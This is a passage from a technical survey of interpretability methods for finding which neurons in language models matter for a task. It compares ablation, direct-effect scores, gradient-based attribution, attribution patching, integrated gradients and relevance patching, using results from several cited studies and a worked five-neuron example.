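They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median attention head or MLP block, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. On this account, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing.

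Spoofing also changed the rankings. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the 156 components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation was the best reference available among the earlier methods, though it is not ground truth.

These components were whole heads and blocks, so ablating one meant replacing many numbers at once. A single neuron moves the residual stream much less, so its effect is probably closer to linear and its mean closer to the optimal constant. The optimised constant also has limits. A component that always conveys strong and exact information may have no neutral value. When the method replaces everything outside a circuit, the chosen constants may activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for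 the task.

### When the choice matters

Other comparisons suggest that zero ablation and mean ablation often give similar results when applied to a small part of a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between samples.

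*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives a reason why zero and mean ablation can agree. It ablated the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical contrast and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The drops had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of the model families, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the mean activations were close to zero, so the two methods were almost the same intervention. In GPT-2, the mean activations were often clearly different from zero. Researchers can therefore check the mean activations first and expect the choice of method to matter where they are far from zero.

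Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer one replacement value, because a replacement can give consistent results that are wrong. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero because mean ablation gave more variable results.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result of a sufficiency test, where the researcher replaces nearly everything. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced the rest of the model. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest was set to zero and in 3% when it was resampled. According to the paper, most of what a model writes to the residual stream pushes away from the predicted token. Setting those components to zero removes that effect, which can make a circuit look more sufficient than it is.

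### The cost of ablating every neuron

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons. Ablating each one separately on 1,000 prompts takes about 459 million forward passes, plus 1,000 unaltered passes for comparison. At 1,000 passes per second, this would take more than five days. This estimate assumes that each neuron is ablated at all token positions at once. If the prompts were fifty tokens long, ablating each position separately would take about 23 billion passes.

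Mozer and Smolensky noted that the computation required for ablation grows with the number of units times the number of training examples, so they used derivatives as a shortcut. Optimal ablation requires even more computation because each neuron needs its own search for a constant.

Ablating a neuron changes nothing in earlier layers, so one can store the results from those layers and recompute only the later ones, which cuts the computation roughly in half on average. One can also filter the neurons first with a score that takes less compute. Keeping the top 1% would reduce the number of passes to about 4.6 million, but a neuron that the filter misses never gets an ablation score. A filter based on the frequency ratio, for example, would discard C.

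### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron with activation z and value weight v adds z·v to the residual stream. This addition affects the output directly, because it stays in the stream until the end of the model, where the output matrix converts the stream into logits. It also affects the output indirectly, by changing the inputs, and therefore the outputs, of later attention blocks and feed-forward layers. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, both direct and indirect.

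The direct effect on a logit difference is approximately

z · (v · u) / s

where u is the output matrix's vector for the right answer minus its vector for the wrong one, and s is the factor by which the final normalisation rescales the stream. All these quantities are available from one ordinary run of the model, so a researcher can compute the direct effects of all neurons without ablating any. The formula also uses the direction of v, which the product of activation and output norm ignores.

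*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, by Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou, calls neurons with a strong direct effect "value neurons". Neurons that help to activate them are "query neurons". The score for value neurons is the log-probability increase,

log p(w | h + A + z·v) − log p(w | h + A)

where w is the right token, h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and A is the output of the layer's attention block. The probability p(w | x) comes from applying the output matrix to the vector x, as if the model ended there. The score therefore skips all later layers, along with the other neurons in the same layer.

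Using the logarithm of the probability changes which layers the score favours. Yu and Ananiadou moved from the initial vector to the final one in 60 equal steps and recorded the probability of the right token. The log probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mainly over the last 20. Ranking by the increase in probability therefore selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while ranking by the increase in log probability also selected some from as early as layer 17.

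### Log-probability increase against other scores

Yu and Ananiadou tested eight scores on factual questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each sentence, they set the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and measured the average probability of the right token. A lower probability means the score found neurons with more influence on the answer.

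| Score used to choose ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from z·v alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation size divided by the right token's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| One divided by the right token's rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Norm of the value weight | 7.1% | 21.3% |
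| Activation size times that norm | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The rank here is the correct token's position when tokens are sorted by the scores from applying the output matrix to the neuron's value weight. Removing the neurons with the largest activations made the correct answer slightly more likely, and including the norm of the value weight did not fix this. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many strongly active neurons promote competing tokens.

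This is the clearest evidence so far that the size of a neuron's contribution poorly predicts its effect on a given answer. It is weaker evidence about contrast scores, because none of the activation-based scores had a reference set. The five scores that use the correct token also had an advantage, since the test measured the probability of that token. The eight scores did not include activation frequency. They also did not include gradients or the full ablation effect of each neuron, so the comparison can't show how many important neurons the log-probability increase misses.

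The paper's own results suggest that a score based only on direct effects misses many important neurons. To find query neurons, Yu and Ananiadou take the inner product of an earlier neuron's contribution with the key weight of a value neuron, which indicates how strongly the earlier neuron helps to activate the value neuron. Ablating 1,000 early feed-forward neurons chosen this way for each sentence lowered the probability of the right token by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. The answer therefore depends heavily on these neurons as a group, but most of the query neurons in the first 60% of the layers did not rank among the top 1,000 value neurons, so a direct-effect score would miss them.

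### NEAT

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) estimates direct effects for a concept instead of a single sentence. It averages the model's last-layer vectors over all tokens of all example texts and feeds this "concept vector" into the model as if it were one input token. It removes each neuron's contribution in turn and sends the altered layer output straight to the final normalisation and output matrix. A neuron's score is the sum of the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of words that represent the concept.

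Averaging first makes the number of passes independent of the number of examples. GPT-2 large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, so with 2,000 examples the number of passes falls from about 369 million to 184,320. This assumes that one averaged vector, taken from the end of the model and inserted at the beginning, activates the same neurons as the original texts. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that suppresses hateful words gets the same score as one that promotes them equally strongly.

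Kavuri and colleagues compared NEAT with seven baselines on GPT-2 large. They switched off ten neurons and measured the average probability of the last token in ten hateful sentences. With NEAT's neurons off, it was about 0.0005%. It was 10.0% with a baseline that ablates neurons on individual sentences, 0.7% with activation size, 39.6% with activation size times norm, and 85.3% with either the log-probability from z·v alone or the probability increase.

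This nearly reverses Yu and Ananiadou's ordering, although both experiments removed ten neurons from the same model. The experiments used different sentences and different versions of some scores. For example, Kavuri and colleagues' version of activation size divided by rank uses the token's rank in the model's final prediction. That rank is the same for every neuron, so this baseline orders neurons exactly as activation size alone does and has identical results.

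NEAT's neurons may also have been important to the model in general. Switching them off made the correct last token extremely unlikely in all ten sentences, as one would expect if they included the critical neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots suspected in Llama-2. The hate-speech experiment has no random control and no neutral sentences, either of which would help distinguish damage to a concept from damage to the whole model.

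A second experiment is more informative about specificity because its score subtracts the effect on words of one gender from the effect on words of the other. Turning off 11 "male" neurons reduced the model's accuracy at identifying the gender of men in short biographies from 98.4% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy for women from 95.1% to 99.2%. Average accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance, because the model now chose feminine words for nearly everyone. The neurons clearly affected the balance between masculine and feminine words, but they could do this by raising the logits of masculine words on any text, without carrying information about the person described.

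## Gradient estimates of ablation effects

Ablating each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B separately on 1,000 prompts takes about 459 million forward passes. Gradients can estimate the same effects with 1,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. A gradient measures how fast the output metric changes as a neuron's activation changes, and extrapolating from that slope gives an estimate of the change an ablation would cause. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all neurons in one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. At 1,000 forward passes per second, the ablations take about five days and the gradient estimate takes about three seconds.

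### Gradient times activation

Take a single prompt, and let m(t) be the output metric when a neuron has activation t and later layers respond as usual. The neuron's real activation is z. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m(t) with its tangent at z:

m(a) ≈ m(z) + (a − z) · ∂m/∂z

The drop in the metric when a replaces z is therefore

m(z) − m(a) ≈ (z − a) · ∂m/∂z

For zero ablation, a is 0 and the estimate is z · ∂m/∂z, the neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient. Averaging this over the task set gives the gradient-times-activation score, which is positive for a neuron that helps the model and negative for one that hurts it. The same backward pass works for any other replacement value, because only a changes. Since the gradient accounts for the neuron's influence through all later layers, the score estimates the total effect, unlike the direct-effect scores of the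 previous section.

The tangent ignores curvature. For zero ablation the exact drop is

z · m′(z) − ½ · z² · m″(ξ)

for some ξ between 0 and z. If the curvature is similar everywhere, the error grows with the square of the activation, so neurons with very large activations get the least reliable estimates.

In the worked example the estimate is perfect.

| Neuron | Average gradient | Gradient times activation | Measured zero ablation |
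|---|---|---|---|
| C (rare and decisive) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A (always on) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B (frequent and weak) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D and E (duplicates) | 0.4 each | 0 each | 0 each |

The gradient alone estimates ablation effects poorly. It ranks B above A because it measures the effect of an extra unit of activation, ignoring that B rarely has much activation to remove. It also gives D and E a score of 0.4 each, entirely from the four prompts on which they are inactive. Activating either one on those prompts would raise the metric, but neither contributes anything there. Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes this credit.

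This example favors the method, though, because its metric is linear in each activation except where D + E reaches 2, and no single-neuron ablation crosses that point.

### An early test on image networks

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, compared the estimate with real ablations. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, and recorded the absolute change in loss. They then checked how closely several quick scores reproduced the ranking of channels by that change. The scores included the absolute value of gradient times activation and Hu and colleagues' percentage of zeros, so the study is a rare direct comparison of activation frequency with measured effects.

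The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the measured ranking. For the last column, Molchanov and colleagues first divided each layer's scores by their L2 norm.

| Score | Within each layer (average) | Across layers, raw | Across layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Estimate from second derivatives | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
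| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Frequency (from percentage of zeros) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Mutual information with the class | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Size of the weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Within layers, gradient times activation correlated about twice as strongly with the measured effects as frequency did, and the two magnitude scores fell in between. Gradient times activation did better than frequency in all five combinations of network and dataset, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.81, compared with −0.06 to 0.54 for frequency. The lowest value for frequency came from AlexNet, an older classifier, on ImageNet, where the size of the weights did about as well as gradient times activation (0.57 against 0.58).

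When raw scores are compared across layers, gradient times activation drops to 0.14 and does worse than frequency. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the scores, which changes with depth. Their formula probably contributes too. Removing a channel removes it at every position of the image, so the first-order estimate is a sum over positions, but they take an average. A channel in VGG-16's first layer has 256 times as many positions as one in its last convolutional layer, so averaging makes early channels look far less important than they are. Frequency is a proportion, so it doesn't have this problem.

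These correlations are for channels in ReLU image networks, and the loss covers all classes. None of the scores uses a reference set, so the results don't show how well a frequency ratio would find the channels for one class. The ranking measured by ablation is fairly stable. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) repeated a similar comparison with ablations measured on test images instead of training images. The two rankings had a correlation of 95.67%, and the order of the scoring methods didn't change.

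### Attribution patching

The same estimate works for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value comes from a matched prompt. For subject-verb agreement, the original might be "The parents" and the contrasting prompt "The parent". If z is a neuron's activation on the original x and z′ its activation at the same position on the contrasting prompt x′, the estimate becomes

(z − z′) · ∂m/∂z

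with the gradient computed on x. Researchers call this attribution patching, a name that comes from Neel Nanda. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has. A neuron that responds equally to both prompts scores zero even if the prediction depends on it heavily, so the comparison with a reference input is already part of the score.

The estimate depends on which of the two prompts is used to compute the gradient. Suppose D and E are both at 2.0 on the original prompt and both silent on the contrasting prompt. On the original, D's gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, and replacing D alone would change nothing. On the contrasting prompt, D's gradient is 1, so the estimate is 2, and copying D's activation into that prompt would raise the metric by 2. Both estimates are correct, since the model can do without D while E is active, but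 D can also supply the whole term by itself.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching on single feed-forward neurons, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such units, too many to patch one by one. They propose filtering units by the absolute value of their estimated effects, then measuring the real effects, starting with the largest estimates. These measurements quickly expose overestimates, so the harmful errors are underestimates, which cause the filter to miss units with large effects.

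Kramár and colleagues judged methods by how many forward passes they needed to find the units with the largest real effects in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For neurons, they used prompts to be completed with a city's country, prompts to be completed with "a" or "an", and ordinary text. The alternatives patched units in random order, patched random subsets and compared averages, or patched blocks of units and searched within the most influential ones. Attribution patching beat all of them. It did only slightly worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to need a carefully matched pair. The comparison didn't include any score based on activations alone.

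### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which the estimate misses important units. The first is saturation, where a function has levelled off at the current activation. Its slope there is near zero, even though a large change would bring the activation back to the steep part. Suppose neuron E didn't exist and D had an activation of 3.0, so that the shared term was min(3.0, 2). Removing D would lower the metric by 2, but the gradient at 3.0 is zero, so the estimate is too. In the original example, by contrast, D's score of 0 correctly predicts the effect of removing D alone.

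In transformers, saturation is worst in attention. Each head turns its scores for the earlier positions into weights that add up to 1, and when one position has nearly all the weight, small changes to the scores have almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues correct this for queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra forward passes. For feed-forward neurons, they read the activation after the activation function instead of before it, so the neuron's own nonlinearity can't distort the estimate, though saturation in later layers still can.

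The second failure is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is too large by just 4%, it becomes −4.992, and the estimated total is 0.008, 25 times too small. Their remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then average the absolute estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect leaves less of it to cancel the direct effect, so the neuron's average estimate is no longer close to zero.

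On the city prompts in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this remedy corrected the three worst misses among the neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so the effects that cancelled must have run through different later layers. The remedy needs one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts.

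No correction guarantees that every important unit is found, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked units and use the results to put an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. Researchers who filter neurons by frequency or magnitude could use the same check.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a more general answer to saturation. It averages the slope at many points between the replacement value and the real activation. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues designed it in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs. Others have since adapted it to neurons, and their versions differ in which values they vary along the path from replacement to real.

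In the first version, only the neuron itself moves, from a to z:

(z − a) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂z dα, with the gradient at activation a + α(z − a)

Integrating the slope along the path gives exactly the total change in m, m(z) − m(a). If only one neuron changes along the path, this is that neuron's ablation effect. For the saturated neuron with an activation of 3.0, the slope is 1 over the first two thirds of the path and 0 afterwards, which gives the correct effect of 2. D in the original example gets 0, because E stays at 2.0 and the shared term is at its maximum throughout the path. But using a separate path with several steps for every neuron takes more computation than ablating every neuron once.

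In the second version, all neurons move together. On a prompt where D and E are both at 2.0, their sum is 4α. The slope is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so D's score is 2.0 × ½ = 1. That is halfway between the 0 and the 2 that attribution patching gave at the two ends of the path. Since D is active on six of the ten task prompts, its average score is 0.6.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
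|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron moves | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons move | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.59 |

The scores from the joint path add up to the average metric on the task prompts, 2.59. The other two rows fall short by 1.2, which is exactly what D and E contribute as a pair. So the joint path gives scores to duplicates that single ablations miss, but D's score of 0.6 no longer predicts the effect of removing D.

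Papers use the name "integrated gradients" for different methods, and Arora and colleagues distinguish the versions in current use. In IG-activations, the neuron's own activation is varied, as in the first version. In conductance and IG-inputs, the model's input moves from a contrasting prompt to the original, which changes all the neurons' activations. Conductance multiplies each small change in a neuron's activation by the gradient at that point on the path and sums the products. IG-inputs averages the gradient over the whole path and multiplies it by the neuron's total change. The two agree if the activation changes at a steady rate. But suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and stays there, while its gradient is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second. Conductance is then 0, and IG-inputs gives 1.

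Their formula for IG-activations describes a separate path for each neuron, but they report using only ten backward passes, too few for hundreds of thousands of separate paths. Presumably they vary many neurons at once, for example all those in a layer. D's score would then depend on whether E is in the same layer.

The estimate also depends on the number of steps. With three steps, at α = ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the slope for D is 1 only at the first step, so the estimate is 0.67 instead of 1. More steps reduce the error, but each one requires another pass.

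### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, takes a different approach to the curvature. It keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes the rules for computing the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The forward run and all activations stay the same. In the backward pass, each nonlinear operation becomes a multiplication by a constant:

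- For normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- For Swish and GELU, which multiply an input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- For attention, RelP treats the weights on the positions as constants.
- For gated layers, RelP halves the gradient that flows back through the product of the two branches.

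Swish reaches its lowest point, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28. The Swish rule freezes the sigmoid factor at 0.218, which gives −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, the same as the output. Halving the scores in gated layers prevents double counting. If the two branches are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but adding up each branch times its gradient gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12.

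Normalisation shows both a strength and a weakness of RelP. In a residual stream with just two entries, 3 and 4, dividing by their root mean square, 3.54, turns the first entry into 0.85. The ordinary gradient assigns 0.54 to the first entry and −0.54 to the second. These contributions always cancel, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the normalised result. RelP freezes the divisor, so it assigns 0.85 to the first entry and 0 to the second. Setting the first entry to zero removes 0.85, as RelP predicts. But setting the second entry to zero raises the normalised first entry to 1.41, so the second entry's effect is −0.57, which is close to the ordinary gradient's estimate but not to RelP's estimate of 0.

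RelP can't detect a neuron that works by changing the size of the residual stream or where a later head attends. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that Llama-2 has "critical neurons" that act through normalisation, and RelP would miss these.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward blocks, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They found similar but mostly smaller gains across eight models, with the least improvement for attention outputs. Patching a whole block changes many numbers at once, which is when a linear approximation is least likely to be accurate. The figure of 0.006 therefore doesn't carry over to single neurons, for which Kramár and colleagues found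 that attribution patching works well. RelP also needs suitable rules for each model architecture, while an ordinary gradient works for any of them.

### Choice of target

Computing a gradient score requires a target, the quantity to differentiate. One possible target is the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. The wrong answer is easy to choose for "is" versus "are", but the choice is arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

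Using the log-probability of the right token as the metric avoids having to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but it weights prompts unequally. If only two tokens are plausible, its gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference times 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token. A prompt with p = 0.6 then gets 40 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. Both metrics rank neurons the same way within each prompt, but an average of log-probability gradients over prompts mainly reflects those with lower p. If the model performs the task well, these may be the least typical prompts.

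In a study of questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the target, which doesn't require a right answer. However, a neuron that raises all logits equally gets a high score with this target, even though it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hurt

A neuron's score can differ in sign from its activation. A neuron with a negative activation helps if its gradient is also negative, because the product is then positive. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with clear roles and marked 13 of them as having negative activations. One of these 13, in layer 23, promotes naming a capital. Changing its strength alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of their 50 questions. A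 frequency score computed from activations would count all 13 as silent on this prompt, though a count at the gate could still register some of them.

Whether to keep the sign of the score depends on its purpose. The sign matters for finding neurons that support a behaviour, since a neuron that works against the right answer shouldn't be on the list. In the agreement experiments, the neuron that helped most on sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" scored 0.516, while another late neuron scored −0.138. The absolute value works better for finding neurons that can be deleted safely. Molchanov and colleagues tested both with measured ablations. Deleting the channels with the smallest absolute effects preserved more accuracy than deleting those whose removal lowered the loss most, even though each removal in the second group looked beneficial by itself. Large changes in either direction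 seem to destabilise the network once they add up.

Averaging signed scores can also hide a neuron's importance when the target is the training loss. If we multiply all of a neuron's output weights by a number c, the slope of the loss with respect to c, at c = 1, is the sum of activation times gradient over the training data. At the end of successful training that slope is near zero, since otherwise adjusting the weights would lower the loss further. The signed average is therefore close to zero for every neuron, however important it is. The argument doesn't apply to a single task or to a logit difference, but signed scores may cancel this way when researchers compute them on a broad reference set.

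Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimated effect for each prompt pair before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. A researcher therefore needs the original signed values to see which neurons help.

### Pooling over tokens

A neuron has one activation and one gradient at each position, so its scores across positions must be combined. To first order, the effect of ablating a neuron at all positions is the sum of its scores. Averaging instead gives less weight to each token of a long prompt, much as Molchanov and colleagues' average over image positions shrank the scores of early layers. Taking absolute values before summing gives a positive score to a neuron that helps at one position and hurts equally at another, although removing it everywhere would change little.

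Scoring only the last position can miss much of a neuron's effect. One layer-19 neuron in Arora and colleagues' experiment responds to plural subjects. For "The secretaries near the cars", it scored 0.151 at the subject, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the last noun, so the last position accounts for only a third of the total. They found that middle-layer neurons for the noun's grammatical number acted at the subject and the preposition, while very late neurons for the verb's number acted at the final word. Scoring the final word alone therefore biases the list towards late layers.

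### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring neurons together account for a behaviour. They used four sentence patterns in which a verb must agree with its subject, sometimes across a distracting noun. For each pattern, they computed scores on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and evaluated the selected neurons on 40 further pairs. The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms. As in Kramár and colleagues' tests, a neuron at two positions counts as two units.

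They define the faithfulness of a set of neurons S as

(m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

where m(S) is the metric when every feed-forward neuron outside S is at its mean, m(∅) is the metric when all of them are, and m(full) is the metric of the intact model. A faithfulness of 1 means that the set is sufficient, given intact attention. They also compute the same ratio for the neurons outside the set, which should be 0 if the set is necessary.

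With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B brought both measures close to their ideal values. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do the same, and used ten backward passes where RelP used one. RelP still did better when the scores were computed without the contrasting sentences, using zero as the replacement value. The final tests ran on the original model, with all its nonlinearities, so the result doesn't depend on RelP's simplifications being accurate. Neurons that act only through normalisation or attention patterns apparently matter little for this task.

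The result is strong evidence that a gradient score can find a small sufficient set. It doesn't show how much worse a simpler score would do, because the experiment compares only gradient methods. The agreement task also suits gradient methods well, since its sentences follow fixed patterns and the answer is a single word.

RelP's advantage over plain gradients is less consistent than its advantage over integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a public benchmark for locating the parts of a model behind five tasks, using connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of neurons. The benchmark measures how much the selected parts' performance differs from the full model's, so lower is better. RelP and attribution patching with a plain gradient both averaged 0.08, while the two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and a random selection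 averaged 0.74.

### Finding neurons without a task

The search by Shilov and colleagues, which started from ten million prompts instead of a task, gives a broader test of gradient scores. For each prompt, they took the token that Llama-3.1-8B considered most likely and scored each neuron at the last position by

| z · ∂ log p / ∂z |

where p is the probability of that token. Because the target is the model's own prediction, the procedure needs no right answers.

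The first check of the score used 28 neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had linked to addition by a different method. On plain sums, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that the other method had marked for those questions.

To group the neurons, they counted how often each pair appeared together among the top five per layer. A neuron that is often in the top five will appear there with almost every other neuron, so they measured how far each pair's count exceeded what the two neurons' individual frequencies would predict. They linked the pairs with a large excess and used a clustering algorithm, at several levels of detail, to find tightly linked groups. This is an unusual use of frequency because it counts how often a neuron is among the most influential instead of how often it is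 active.

They then tested each group by ablation on new prompts. A group passes on a prompt if three conditions hold for the same set of layers:

- Zeroing the group shifts the model's prediction by at least 0.7 in KL divergence.
- Zeroing everything except the "always on" neurons in those layers also shifts it by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter.
- Keeping only the group and the "always on" neurons shifts it by at most 0.2.

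Groups of up to 128 neurons passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Belonging to such a group doesn't make a neuron individually necessary, as the six "an" neurons showed.

### Eight scores compared

Shilov and colleagues repeated the procedure on one million prompts with eight scores, changing only the rule that picks the top five neurons per layer. They evaluated the resulting groups on the same 852,263 prompts. Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one of the first 10,000 groups passed the tests.

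| Score used to pick neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient (model's top token) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient (actual next token) | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient (margin between top two tokens) | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups (baseline) | 2.91% |
| Activation size times output norm | 2.74% |
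| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

Using a gradient mattered far more than the choice of target. Activation times gradient covered 3.7 times as many prompts as activation size, while changing the target lowered coverage by about one percentage point. The gradient alone also did much better than any score that didn't use a gradient, but worse than activation times gradient, as one would expect if the gradient alone gives high scores to neurons that have little activation to remove.

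Multiplying activation size by the output norm barely improved on activation size alone. Shi and colleagues had preferred that product to gradient scores because gradients can be noisy, but here the gradient scores did much better despite any noise. Their task was refusal, which can take many forms over many tokens, so this comparison doesn't establish which score is better for that task. It does suggest that, for predicting a single next token, the direction of a neuron's output matters much more than its size.

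The eight scores could not have included activation frequency, because each score ranks neurons on a single prompt at a single position, and frequency can only be measured across many inputs. For the same reason, the poor result for activation size isn't direct evidence against contrast scores, which average over a whole task set and compare it with a reference set. The standardised activation is the closest of the eight to a contrast score, since it compares a neuron's activation with its usual level, and it performed worst. But it used one prompt at a time, so it couldn't benefit from a response that is consistent across a task.

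Shilov and colleagues built the shuffled baseline from the groups found with activation times gradient that had passed on at least one prompt, swapping neurons between groups within each layer. The baseline therefore contains only neurons that the gradient score had selected and that belonged to a successful group. A matched random control would draw from all the neurons in each layer, and would probably cover fewer prompts than the shuffled groups. The three activation scores fell slightly below the shuffled baseline, but this doesn't mean they are worse than choosing neurons at random.

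Coverage measures a whole pipeline, and the score is only the first step. Under a magnitude score, neurons with large activations on nearly every prompt would fill many of the top-five lists, leaving little information about which neurons work together. Dividing by each neuron's usual level should reduce this problem but didn't help, so this problem can't be the whole explanation. The tests also zero the selected neurons and measure the change in the next-token prediction, which is close to what activation times gradient estimates. This favours the gradient scores, but that seems fair when the aim is to find neurons the output depends on.

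## Neurons that matter only in groups

In the worked example, setting either D or E to zero on its own doesn't change the output metric, because each compensates for the loss of the other, but setting both to zero lowers the metric by an average of 1.2 on the task prompts. The largest drop from removing a single neuron is 1.0, for C. A researcher who ranked the neurons by their individual ablation effects and discarded the bottom two would lose nearly half of the metric's average of 2.59.

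Single ablations can also overcount. Suppose the shared term were min(D, E), so that the model needed both neurons. Removing either one would have an effect of 1.2, and so would removing both. The two ablation scores would add up to 2.4, twice what the pair contributes. One measure of such interactions is the effect of removing both neurons minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This difference is 0 for neurons that work independently, 1.2 for the duplicates and −1.2 for the min(D, E) pair.

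Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. At 1,000 forward passes per second, testing them all on one prompt would take more than three years. Even testing every pair would miss a group of three interchangeable neurons, because removing any two of them still has no effect.

### Six neurons for "an"

A researcher can test every combination of neurons in a small group. Shilov and colleagues did this for the six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an", using 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests. They zeroed all other feed-forward neurons in the group's six layers, except the "always on" ones, and then tried keeping each of the 64 possible subsets of the six. The table shows the mean KL divergence from the original prediction for some of these subsets.

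| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layer 14 and layer 5 only | 0.07 |
| Layer 5 and layer 12 only | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself. Adding it to an empty group lowers the divergence by 3.88, but adding it to the other five neurons lowers the divergence by only about 0.01. Its importance therefore depends on which other neurons are present. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as "redundant voting", in which the neurons' contributions are unequal but partly interchangeable.

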